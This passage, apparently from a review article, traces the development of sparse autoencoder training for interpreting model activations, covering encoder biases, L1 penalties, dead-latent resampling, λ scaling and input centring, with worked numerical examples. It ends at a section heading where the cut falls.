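Arpit and colleagues argued that an encoder with no bias can't make its code very sparse. They assumed that the data have a mean of zero, that every input dimension has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated, and that the encoder rows have limited length. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Without a bias, a latent's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder row with the input.
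2. Since the average input is zero, the average pre-activation is also zero. This holds for any encoder row, at every step of training.
3. The latent can then fire rarely only if a few large positive values balance many small negative ones. To fire on 1% of inputs, its average value when on must be 99 times its average distance below zero when off.
4. The limit on row length also limits how large the positive values can be, and so how rarely the latent can fire.

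A ReLU can sometimes produce a sparse code without a bias. Suppose a feature is present at strength 1 in 1% of inputs, and nothing else in the data has a component along its direction. After centring, the dot product with that direction is 0.99 when the feature is present and −0.01 when it is absent, so a ReLU without a bias keeps the first value and sets the second to zero. But if another feature overlapped with this direction and added just 0.02, the latent would fire even when the original feature was absent. A negative bias makes such errors less likely because the dot product must be larger before the latent fires.

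Arpit and colleagues also proved that a training step lowers the average pre-activation whenever the penalty's slope with respect to the bias is larger than the steepest slope the reconstruction error can have. This proof additionally assumes that the reconstruction errors behave like independent Gaussian noise. For an L1 penalty on ReLU latents, the penalty's slope is λ times the fraction of inputs on which the latent fires. The condition is therefore easiest to meet early in training, when latents fire often, and may no longer hold once they fire rarely.

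Arpit and colleagues tested a penalty that has no effect on the bias. The contractive autoencoder penalises the sensitivity of the code to small changes in the input, measured by the squared slopes of the latents. For a ReLU latent whose encoder row has length 1, the squared slope is 1 when the latent is on and 0 when it is off, so the penalty is the number of active latents, L0, times a coefficient. They trained such autoencoders on handwritten digits and small colour image patches, with coefficients from 0 to 1, and the fraction of active units stayed the same throughout. The penalty measures sparsity directly, but gradient descent can't minimise it because the gradient of a count is zero wherever it is defined.

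### A bias large enough to cover the interference

The more interference the bias has to remove, the more negative it should be. *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) gives the calculation for artificial data in which the true features are known. Each input is a sum of at most k dictionary directions with positive strengths. The directions have length 1 and mutual coherence μ, and each encoder row lies within a distance δ of its true direction.

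An active feature of strength 1 can then add at most δ + μ to the pre-activation of any other latent. If the average strength is m₁, the expected interference from k active features is at most m₁k(δ + μ). Rangamani and colleagues set the bias to minus twice this bound. They proved that, with high probability, the ReLU turns on exactly the latents whose features are present, provided none of those features is too weak.

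Suppose ten features are active, with strengths between 0.7 and 1.3 and an average of 1, and δ and μ are both 0.01. The bias is −2 × 10 × 0.02 = −0.4. The total interference on an absent feature's latent is at most 10 × 1.3 × 0.02 = 0.26, which is less than 0.4, so the latent stays off. The weakest active feature contributes at least 0.69 to its own latent. Even if interference reduces this by 0.26, the remaining 0.43 is more than 0.4, so the latent turns on.

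However, the proof's conditions are strict. If all features have the same strength and the encoder rows are perfect, k can be no more than 1/(3μ). The GPT-2 dictionaries discussed earlier have a μ of at least 0.035, so the proof covers at most nine active features, while the SAE used about 36. Like the lasso guarantee, this is a worst-case limit, and an encoder may still work well above it.

Rangamani and colleagues also proved that the gradient of the squared reconstruction error is close to zero when the weights are near the true dictionary. Training that starts there would therefore change the weights little, even without an L1 penalty. Their simulations suggest a local minimum nearby, but the simulated inputs had no more than two or three active features each. The theory does not explain how training would reach the right dictionary from random weights. It also sets the bias by a formula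 that uses the true strengths and number of active features, whereas an SAE has to learn its biases without this information.

### The bias also changes the values

In the example above, the weakest active feature has a strength of 0.7, but its latent may output as little as 0.03. The bias that keeps absent features off also reduces the value of every feature that is present.

*Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (Konda, Memisevic and Krueger, 2014) reports that training autoencoders with common penalties drives their biases to large negative values, and it describes the conflict this creates. Hidden units both select which directions take part in the reconstruction and set the weight of each one, and a negative bias helps with the selection but distorts the weights. In the Gaussian case with a bias of −2s, the dot product of the input with the encoder row averages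 2.37s when the latent fires, but the latent's output averages only 0.37s. An SAE can lengthen the encoder row to raise the outputs, but this multiplies them all by the same factor, so an input just above the threshold still gives a value near zero.

To separate the two jobs, Konda and colleagues used an activation function that outputs the dot product unchanged if it is above a threshold, and zero otherwise. They set the threshold to 1 in most experiments and trained on reconstruction error alone. JumpReLU, which SAE researchers adopted a decade later, has the same shape but learns its thresholds.

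They judged the resulting codes by how well a classifier could use them to recognise objects in small colour images. After further training on the labels, their best network reached 64.1% accuracy. A contractive autoencoder reached 63.9%, so the new activation function made little difference to the best result. Removing the biases and thresholds after training helped more, but it makes the code much denser. This is not a problem for classification, but an SAE's code has to stay sparse for people to interpret it.

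### Adding the parts one at a time

Few experiments separate the effect of the ReLU from that of the L1 penalty. *Sparse Koopman Autoencoders Identify Local Dynamical Regimes in Multibasin Systems* (2026) includes one, although it is about forecasting dynamical systems, not interpreting language models. A Koopman autoencoder encodes the current state of a system, multiplies the code by a learned matrix once per time step, and decodes the result to give a forecast.

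The experiment used 15 artificial two-dimensional systems, each with several basins of attraction, which are regions that lead to different long-run behaviours. All the encoders had two hidden layers and a code of 256 latents. The first version used tanh, a sigmoid-shaped function, in its hidden layers and no activation function on the code. Each later version changed one component. The errors below are mean squared errors over the whole forecast.

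| Encoder | Error over 100 steps | Error over 1,000 steps | Zeros in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh hidden layers | 0.654 | 2.91 | 0% |
| ReLU hidden layers | 0.0541 | 0.229 | 0% |
| ReLU on the code as well | 0.0347 | 0.116 | 52% |
| L1 penalty as well | 0.0269 | 0.0897 | 63% |

Most of the improvement came from the ReLUs in the hidden layers, which cut the error by a factor of about 12. An SAE has no such layers. Adding a ReLU to the code reduced the error by a further factor of 1.56 over 100 steps and 1.97 over 1,000. It also set about half of the code's entries to zero, close to the fraction the Gaussian calculation gives for a mean pre-activation of zero.

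The experiment tested the L1 penalty on 225 pairs of runs, 15 for each of 15 systems, with the same random seed in both runs of a pair. The penalty made the code sparser in every pair. The average error fell by a factor of about 1.3, but the improvement was statistically significant in only one system. The penalty did not significantly raise the error in any system.

This penalty was mild by SAE standards, since it left about 94 of the 256 latents active. The result therefore doesn't show that L1 is harmless at the sparsity levels used for language models, where a few dozen active latents have to represent a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

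## The 2023 recipe: ReLU, centring and L1 combined to read language models

Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work on superposition gave researchers a reason to try sparse coding on language models, since a sparse code might recover a model's features if the model stores them as overlapping directions. One group tested the idea on artificial data later that year, and by October 2023 two teams had published work using SAEs to find interpretable features in language models.

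### A test with known features

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, began with synthetic data because nobody knows the true features of a language model. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made each input a weighted sum of a few of them. They then trained an SAE with a ReLU, an encoder bias, decoder columns of length 1 and an L1 penalty, but did not centre the inputs.

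To score the SAE, they paired each true direction with the most similar dictionary direction and averaged the cosine similarities, which are 1 for directions that coincide. With λ between about 0.03 and 0.3, the SAE recovered almost all the true directions. With a lower λ, it could still reconstruct the data well but used the wrong directions, as they had thought it might. With a higher λ, too few latents fired. The dictionary could be up to eight times larger than the number of true features and still recover nearly all of them.

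The results on a small six-layer language model were less clear. SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different directions, which would be unlikely if they had all found the true ones. Sharkey later suspected that these SAEs had trained on too little data.

Other researchers soon reproduced the artificial-data result. One was Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, according to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023).

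### Two designs for language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They mainly studied the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a model adds its output. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published their work on the 512 neurons in the MLP layer of Anthropic's one-layer model. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), by a member of Cunningham and Ewart's team, credits the Conjecture report as the starting point for both projects, but leaves open how directly the report influenced Anthropic.

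| | SAEs for Pythia | SAEs for Anthropic's one-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Residual stream, 512 or 1,024 entries | MLP layer, 512 entries |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Separate |
| Encoder bias | Yes | Yes |
| Centring | None | Learned pre-encoder bias |
| Dictionary directions | Length 1 | Length 1 |
| Training vectors | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dead latents | No special treatment | Resampling |

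With tied weights, each latent uses the same direction to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. Cunningham and colleagues expected the two directions to be nearly the same even without tying. Tying them halved the memory the SAE needed and removed any doubt about which direction to interpret. Tied weights did no harm on the residual stream, but many latents died on the MLP layers. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to interpret, so those latents no longer formed an overcomplete dictionary. More latents survived when the encoder and decoder had separate weights.

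*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) gives further evidence for separate encoder and decoder weights. Nanda trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on a different one-layer model and compared each latent's encoder row with its decoder column. The median cosine similarity was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Like Bricken and colleagues, Nanda attributes the difference to interference between overlapping features, which the encoder row has to avoid.

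The designs also differ in their biases. The Pythia SAEs have no decoder bias, so their latents also have to reconstruct the average activation vector. Bricken and colleagues added a pre-encoder bias after SAEs without one failed on artificial data.

### What the early experiments tested

Cunningham and colleagues measured interpretability much as O'Neill and colleagues later did, by how well GPT-4's descriptions of latents predicted the latents' activity. The latents scored far higher than individual neurons, random directions and directions found by standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The reconstructions also lost information. Replacing the real activations with them at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it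 predicts text, from 25 to 40, equivalent to a rise of ln(40/25), or 0.47, in next-token loss.

In one experiment, researchers tested the effect of the L1 penalty separately. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They then replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa", ran the model again, and copied latent values from this second run into the first until the predictions matched. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty needed fewer changes than PCA did, but an SAE trained with λ = 0 had no such advantage. So besides reducing the number of active latents, the penalty concentrated the information about the name in fewer of them. However, with a larger λ, the predictions remained further from those of the second run, no matter how many latents the researchers changed.

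The other parts of the recipe had less support. Bricken and colleagues state that they "do not provide rigorous ablation experiments", which remove one component at a time, and instead offer intuition and anecdotal evidence for each choice. They introduced their changes at different stages of the project, and the changes could affect one another. The success of their SAEs shows that the combination works, but not how much the centring or any other part contributed.

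### Eight billion vectors and resampling

To train their SAEs, Bricken and colleagues ran the one-layer model on 40 million passages of text and saved 250 activation vectors from each. They shuffled these 10 billion vectors and used just over 8 billion of them, once each, in a million training steps of 8,192 vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072. More data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret, although this was a subjective judgement.

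During training, some latents stopped firing. To put them back to use, the team resampled them after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps:

1. They listed every latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. They computed the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one input for each dead latent. The probability of drawing an input was proportional to the square of its loss, so an input with three times the loss of another was nine times as likely to come up.
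3. They scaled the chosen input to length 1 and made it the latent's new dictionary direction.
4. They pointed the latent's encoder row in the same direction, gave it a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows, and set its encoder bias to zero.
5. They cleared the optimiser's stored information about the changed weights. The optimiser, Adam, bases each update on running averages of past gradients, and the old averages no longer applied.

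This resets dead latents to respond to the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst. The short encoder row makes them fire weakly at first, so they disturb the other latents less. Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that seemed interpretable. It also worked better than giving dead latents new random weights. But the loss jumped at each resampling, and training became unstable if the team resampled too often.

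Even with resampling, many latents still fired, but extremely rarely, in one SAE on about one token in 10 million. Almost none of these had a recognisable meaning. Nanda found a similar group using a simpler method that gave new random weights to any latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. No latents were dead at the end, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing all of these reduced the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 attributes such latents to the L1 penalty, which can suppress a latent before it has learned a useful direction.

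Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 described a revised recipe that did not use resampling and left fewer than 1% of latents dead at the end of training. The largest dictionaries did not show the same improvement. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the new recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. About 2% of latents were dead in an SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in one with 4 million and 65% in one with 34 million. The largest SAE still had the most live latents, about 12 million.

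### The scale loophole

Both 2023 designs fix the length of the dictionary directions, which are the decoder's columns. Otherwise, training could lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns to match. For example, it could divide the encoder's weights and biases by 10, which divides the whole code by 10, and multiply the decoder columns by 10.

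The SAE worked through by hand earlier, with λ = 1, shows the effect:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Code | (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.15, 0.05, 0, 0) |
| Columns of the active latents | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (10, 0) and (0, 10) |
| Weighted sum of columns | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 term | 2 | 0.2 |
| Loss | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| L0 | 2 | 2 |

The loss falls by 72%, but the same two latents are active and the reconstruction is no better. A factor of 100 would reduce the L1 term to 0.02. If training could continue in this way, the penalty would become too weak to switch any latents off.

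Tied weights narrow the loophole but don't close it. A longer decoder column also means a longer encoder row, which raises the code, but a negative encoder bias can lower it again. Suppose a feature always has a strength of 1 when present, and its latent has a direction of length 10 and an encoder bias of −9.9. The latent outputs 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 and contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the reconstruction, as before.

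The 2023 fix was to keep every dictionary direction at length 1. The simplest way is to rescale the columns after each training step. But a column's gradient usually has a part that points along the column and would only change its length. Rescaling undoes that change, but Adam still includes this part of the gradient in its running averages. Bricken and colleagues therefore removed it before each step, which lowered the loss slightly. For a column of (1, 0) and a gradient of (3, 1), removing that part leaves (0, 1).

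Rescaling is still necessary, because a sideways step also lengthens a column. Moving (1, 0) by (0, 0.1) gives (1, 0.1), whose length is about 1.005. Nanda removed the lengthwise part of the gradient but forgot to rescale the columns, and their lengths drifted away from 1.

The April 2024 recipe instead lets the columns take any length and multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its column:

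loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖,

where d_i is the decoder column of latent i. In the rescaled example, the penalty is 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 2, the same as before rescaling, so there is nothing to gain by making the code smaller.

After training, Anthropic divides each column by its length and multiplies the matching encoder row and bias by the same number. The resulting SAE has columns of length 1 and the same reconstructions and loss, so the lowest achievable loss is the same under both repairs. Any advantage of the newer repair must come from how training proceeds. Anthropic considered this repair the most important change since 2023, but had not tested every change in the new recipe separately. The recipe also dropped the pre-encoder bias.

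### Making λ comparable

A poor choice of λ can ruin an SAE. In Nanda's first attempts, λ was too high and almost every latent died. A value of 0.003 worked, but it could be far too high or too low for another SAE, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations and on how the researcher writes the loss.

Suppose every activation vector becomes c times as long. An SAE can reconstruct the new vectors equally well, relative to their length, if its code and decoder bias also become c times as large. If the squared error was E and the L1 term was L, the new loss is

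c²E + λcL = c²(E + (λ/c)L).

The factor c² in front doesn't affect which SAE has the lowest loss, so λ now has the effect that λ/c had before. On vectors ten times as long, a λ of 5 has the same effect as a λ of 0.5 on the original vectors.

The average length of activation vectors varies between models and layers. Anthropic's 2024 recipe therefore multiplies the whole dataset by one constant, chosen so that vectors with n entries have an average length of √n. For 512 entries this is about 22.6, so a dataset with an average length of 5 needs a constant of about 4.5. This scaling preserves the vectors' relative lengths. The suggested default is λ = 5, which Templeton and colleagues note is meaningful only with this scaling.

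Summing or averaging the terms of the loss also matters. Because Bricken and colleagues average the squared error but not the L1 term, their loss is

E/n + λL = (E + nλL)/n.

Their λ therefore acts like nλ in a loss that sums both terms. With 512 entries, a λ of 0.01 would act like 5.12.

Averaging the L1 term over the m latents has the opposite effect, dividing λ by m. The Conjecture team did this in 2022 and found that larger dictionaries needed a larger λ. Much of that increase came from the averaging. If a dictionary doubles in size but the same number of latents fire at the same strengths, the average halves, and so does the effect of the penalty. Sharkey later called the choice "pretty silly", because it meant the team had to search for the right λ and dictionary size together.

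The 2024 recipe also introduces the penalty gradually, raising λ linearly from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training. In a run of 200,000 steps with a final λ of 5, it reaches 2.5 after 5,000 steps and 5 after 10,000. Like the staged increase that Goroshin and LeCun used, this slow start may help keep latents from dying before they learn a useful direction, a problem Anthropic described in February.

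### What a larger λ costs

None of these adjustments determines how sparse the code should be. Cunningham and colleagues varied λ and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural choice. The training loss can't be used to choose λ either, because its value changes with λ. Anthropic chose the λ whose latents were most useful for later analysis.

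The April 2024 update reports results for three values of λ on a one-layer and a four-layer model. Every SAE had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps of 4,096 vectors.

| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
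| | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

On the one-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 5 removes about 61 active latents per input and lowers loss recovered by 1.9 percentage points. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes only 19 more but lowers loss recovered by another 5.0 points. On average, each latent removed in the second step reduces loss recovered by more than eight times as much as each one removed in the first. We would expect this if the penalty removes the weakest latents first.

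Input scaling gives λ roughly the same meaning across models and layers, but the table also shows that the same λ doesn't produce the same sparsity. At λ = 5, the average number of active latents ranges from 33 to 70, and at λ = 2 it ranges from 82 to 264.

Small differences in L0 may not mean much. In some of Anthropic's tests, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1%, but reduced L0 by 30%. Training minimises L1, and codes with nearly the same L1 can have quite different numbers of active latents.

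### Later use

Several of these training methods are still used in recipes that have dropped the L1 penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2025 replaces the ReLU and the L1 penalty, but keeps the input scaling and still weights each latent's penalty by the length of its column. It also extends the gradual increase in the penalty to the whole of training. Stevens's practical guide *Training SAEs*, last updated in November 2025, recommends input scaling, columns of length 1, a pre-encoder bias, and an activation function that keeps a fixed number of latents and needs no L1 penalty.

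Some researchers still use the original combination. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied it to ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image model that Sharma had trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The model divides each image into a grid of 49 patches and computes a 768-entry vector for each patch. Sharma subtracted the average training vector from every input, then trained an SAE with a ReLU, an L1 penalty and 8,192 latents. The SAE was trained for 100 passes over roughly 390,000 vectors from about 8,000 images. Its reconstructions explained 99.78% of the variance in new activations.

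The penalty was very light. Sharma set λ to 0.01 but averaged both terms of the loss. In a loss that sums them, the equivalent λ is 0.01 × 768/8,192, or about 0.0009. In the one-latent lasso, this λ would subtract less than 0.0005 from each value. By comparison, one latent that responds to the fairings under aircraft wings has an average value of 0.63 on its 50 strongest patches. Sharma's loss also has no factor for the length of the decoder columns, so the scale loophole could weaken the penalty further unless the code fixes their length another way.

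Several latents nevertheless matched recognisable parts of aircraft, such as the cabin windows of business jets and the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were less specific, including one that responded mostly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s.

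## Centring the input: from a practical habit in 2023 to an explanation in 2026

Researchers have applied centring less consistently than the other parts of the 2023 recipe. Bricken and colleagues subtracted a learned vector from every input, Cunningham and colleagues subtracted nothing, and Anthropic dropped the subtraction in 2024. A detailed account of when and why centring matters came only in 2026.

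### What the subtraction changes

Centring changes where training starts but not what the encoder can compute, since an uncentred encoder can produce the same code with a bias of b_e − W_e b_d. Encoder biases often start at zero. With centred inputs, this is equivalent to starting an uncentred encoder with a different bias for each latent, which cancels the effect of the average input.

Suppose a dataset has only two inputs, (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their mean is (10, 0), and only the second entry tells them apart. Four latents with encoder biases of zero give these pre-activations for the two inputs:

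| Encoder row | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 6.8 and 5.2 | 0.8 and −0.8 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 5.2 and 6.8 | −0.8 and 0.8 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −5.2 and −6.8 | 0.8 and −0.8 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −6.8 and −5.2 | −0.8 and 0.8 |

Without centring, the top two latents fire on both inputs and the bottom two never fire, whereas centring makes each latent fire on exactly one of the two inputs.

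Centring also changes the training steps. For a single input x, the gradient for a latent's encoder row is some number g times (x − b_d), and the gradient for its encoder bias is g. If b_d stays fixed, a step of size s changes the latent's pre-activation on another input x′ by

−sg[(x − b_d)·(x′ − b_d) + 1].

Without centring, a step computed on (10, 1) gives a bracket of 102 for that input and 100 for (10, −1), so it changes both pre-activations by almost the same amount. With centring, the brackets are 2 and 0, so the step changes the latent's pre-activation for (10, 1) but not for (10, −1).

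### Ways to centre

Researchers use "centring" for several different operations:

- Mean-centring subtracts the average of the training vectors from every input. Sharma did this with the aircraft images.
- Median-centring subtracts the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the training vectors. The mean instead minimises the total squared distance, so a few extreme vectors affect it more.
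- A learned pre-encoder bias changes during training along with the other weights. It can start at zero, the mean or the geometric median.
- Per-example centring subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries. LayerNorm, a normalisation step inside many language models, does this and then rescales the vector.

Per-example centring doesn't remove an offset that all the inputs share. For example, the entries of (9, 1, −1) and of (9, −1, 1) both average 3, so per-example centring gives (6, −2, −4) and (6, −4, −2), which still share a first entry of 6. Subtracting the dataset mean, (9, 0, 0), from the inputs instead gives (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

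### What an offset adds to the L1 term

In an SAE without a decoder bias, such as those Cunningham and colleagues trained on Pythia, the latents have to reconstruct the average vector μ on every input. Dictionary directions have length 1, so a latent that points along μ needs a value equal to ‖μ‖, the length of μ, which adds λ‖μ‖ to the loss each time. Using several latents instead can't make the penalty smaller, because when non-negative multiples of unit vectors add up to μ, their coefficients sum to at least ‖μ‖.

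The small SAE in the earlier worked example had λ = 1 and b_d = (1, 3), which has length 3.16. A latent that reconstructed this vector exactly would add 3.16 to the loss on every input, more than the example's total loss of 2.5. It would also raise L0 by 1 while giving no information about the input. Because of shrinkage, the SAE would learn a slightly smaller activation than the exact one, leaving a constant error.

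A decoder bias avoids the L1 penalty because it is not part of the code. But the bias has to learn μ first, and until it does, the latents represent whatever part of μ it is missing.

### How practice diverged

The artificial data that led Bricken and colleagues to add a pre-encoder bias included a constant offset. Their real data also had an offset, because they collected the activations after the language model's own ReLU. No entry could be negative, so any neuron that ever fired had a positive average. Bricken and colleagues initialised the bias at the geometric median.

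A few months later, the subtraction helped to explain an odd result. Nanda had found that very rarely firing latents had almost identical encoder rows, and that the same direction appeared when training started from different random weights. The decoder columns of these latents looked random. Nanda tried forcing the SAE to avoid the shared direction, but the rare latents then clustered around a new one.

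Anthropic gave an explanation in its February 2024 update. Some neurons in the language model are only weakly active across the whole dataset. After the SAE subtracts b_d, these neurons have a nearly constant, nonzero value, so the encoder can use them as an extra bias. If 20 such neurons usually have a centred value of −0.1, an encoder row with a weight of 0.3 on each adds 20 × 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.6 to the pre-activation on almost every input. Whenever the gradient pushes an activation down, training lowers the encoder bias and also makes the contribution from these neurons more negative. The rare latents had lost nearly all their other weights, so their encoder rows pointed the same way.

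Subtracting the exact mean would not prevent this. A neuron that is zero on 99% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 0.1, so its centred value is −0.1 nearly all the time.

Anthropic's revised recipe of April 2024 dropped the subtraction. The encoder became ReLU(W_e x + b_e), with b_d added only at the output, and both biases started at zero. Anthropic gave no reason for the change in the update. It generally adopted changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified training at roughly the same loss, and removing the subtraction may have been one of the simplifications. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe also has no pre-encoder bias, but it sets the starting encoder biases from data so that every latent fires at a chosen rate, which indirectly compensates for the mean.

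In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI kept the practice of subtracting a learned bias from the input. They first subtracted the mean of each vector's entries and scaled the vector to length 1, then subtracted the bias, which started at the geometric median. They found that they could vary the bias's learning rate enormously with little effect on quality. Even with centring, up to 90% of latents died in one test on GPT-2 Small when they neither added an extra loss for dead latents nor started the encoder aligned with the decoder.

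### Latents that are dead before training

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) starts from a large difference between models in the share of SAE latents that are dead. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. On ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

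The layers with many dead latents had a few entries that were large and nearly constant on every input. To see the effect, they split a latent's pre-activation, before any biases, into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ),

where w is the latent's encoder row. The term w·μ is a shift that never changes, while w·(x − μ) is a signal that depends on the input. If one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero by about 1, a weight of 0.01 on the large entry shifts the pre-activation by 10. A weight of −0.01 shifts it by −10, and the signal is then too small to bring it above zero.

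To measure the problem, Simon and colleagues defined the offset ratio

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖,

where σ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each entry of the activation vector. In the two-input example, ‖μ‖ is 10 and ‖σ‖ is 1, so γ is 10. It makes no difference whether the offset sits in one entry or many. One entry with a mean of 1,000 gives the same γ as ten entries with means of 316.

### Predicting the share of dead latents

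The share of latents that start out dead can be estimated from γ alone:

1. Each encoder row starts as a random direction of length 1. In n dimensions, its dot product with a fixed vector v is approximately Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ‖v‖/√n.
2. The shift w·μ therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√n across latents.
3. The signal w·(x − μ) has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√n across inputs.
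4. In a sample of N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26.
5. A latent never fires if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√n. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives −C/γ, so the share of such latents is Φ(−C/γ).

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the formula applies to models of any width. Sample size has little effect, since C rises only from 3.72 to 4.75 as N goes from 10,000 to a million.

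The formula covers latents that a ReLU silences on every input. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest pre-activations, a latent also has to be among those k on at least one input. When γ is large, the latents with the largest shifts win on nearly every input, and the estimated share of dead latents becomes

Φ(t_k − C/γ), with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m),

where m is the number of latents. With k = 64 and m = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The two formulas give:

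| γ | Pre-activation never above zero | Never among the 64 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | about 3% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99% |
| Upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

At γ = 1, the average vector is as long as the typical spread around it, yet a ReLU silences only about one latent in 100,000. At γ = 10, it silences a third. The ReLU figure can't exceed 50% because only half of the random encoder rows point away from μ. The TopK formula is accurate only when γ is above about 3, so its value at γ = 1 is a rough guide.

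Simon and colleagues checked the formulas on artificial data with 50 entries and 100 known features, five of them active at a time. They added a constant to one entry to vary γ from about 1 to 50. The number of dead latents always rose with γ, and the ReLU results closely matched the formula. They also ran a test in which they kept μ fixed and changed the spread, and the results fell on the same curves.

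They then measured γ and the initial death rates for 454 model-layer pairs from 19 language, image, protein and genome models. The rank correlation between γ and the death rate, which is 1 when the two give the same ordering, was 0.82 for latents silenced by the ReLU and 0.89 for latents that never made the top 64.

These correlations depend on how one measures γ. Simon and colleagues normalised each activation vector before measuring γ, because a few very long vectors can inflate σ and hide the offset. The SAEs were still trained on the original vectors. Without normalisation, the correlation in DINOv3-7B, an image model, is −0.61, so layers with higher γ appear to have fewer dead latents.

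The formula can also predict too many dead latents. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signals were about 8 standard deviations above zero, not 4.3, so they activated latents that the formula counts as dead. In layers of ESM3 and a related model with γ between about 5 and 15, the number of dead latents was 5–15% lower than predicted.

### Why training is slow to repair the damage

Since b_d is a learned vector, training should eventually move it to μ and remove the shift, but Simon and colleagues found that this can take far too long. On artificial data with γ of 5 or less, b_d reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had reached only 90% with γ near 20, and only 50–70% with γ of 30 or more. Up to 90% of latents were still dead at the end of the runs with γ of 30 or more.

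One cause is the difference in gradients described above. The gradient for an encoder row includes the input as a factor, so it grows with ‖μ‖, and a small change in the row has a large effect on the pre-activation. The gradient for a bias has no such factor, so the latents that do fire learn to rebuild μ long before b_d does.

This early success slows b_d further, because it removes most of the reconstruction error that would have pushed b_d towards μ. To test this, Simon and colleagues froze all the weights at γ = 20 so that only b_d could learn. b_d then reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

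A dead latent gets no gradient, so it depends on this slow change to recover. With b_d frozen, every latent with an always-negative pre-activation stayed dead for the whole run. Latents that were dead only because they never reached the top k recovered within about 200,000 steps, whether or not b_d was frozen, as the latents that had been reconstructing μ reduced their values and others entered the top k. But the same adjustment pushed the pre-activations of some live latents below zero. These new deaths offset about half of the recoveries at γ = 20 and almost all of them at γ = 30.

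The latents that reconstruct μ fire on every input, with values proportional to ‖μ‖. These experiments used TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. In an L1 SAE, the same latents would add about λ‖μ‖ to the loss on every input until b_d represented μ instead.

γ predicts how many latents start out dead, but how many recover during training also depends on the absolute length of μ. ESM3's ninth layer and AlphaFold3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of latents start out dead on each. But μ has a length of about 500 in the ESM3 layer and 80,000 in AlphaFold3. After equal training, 83% of latents were still dead on ESM3 and 98% on AlphaFold3.

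This may explain why Gao and colleagues found the learning rate of their bias unimportant. They had scaled every input to length 1, so μ could be no longer than 1. They also started the bias at the geometric median, so it needed very little adjustment during training.

### Starting from the centre

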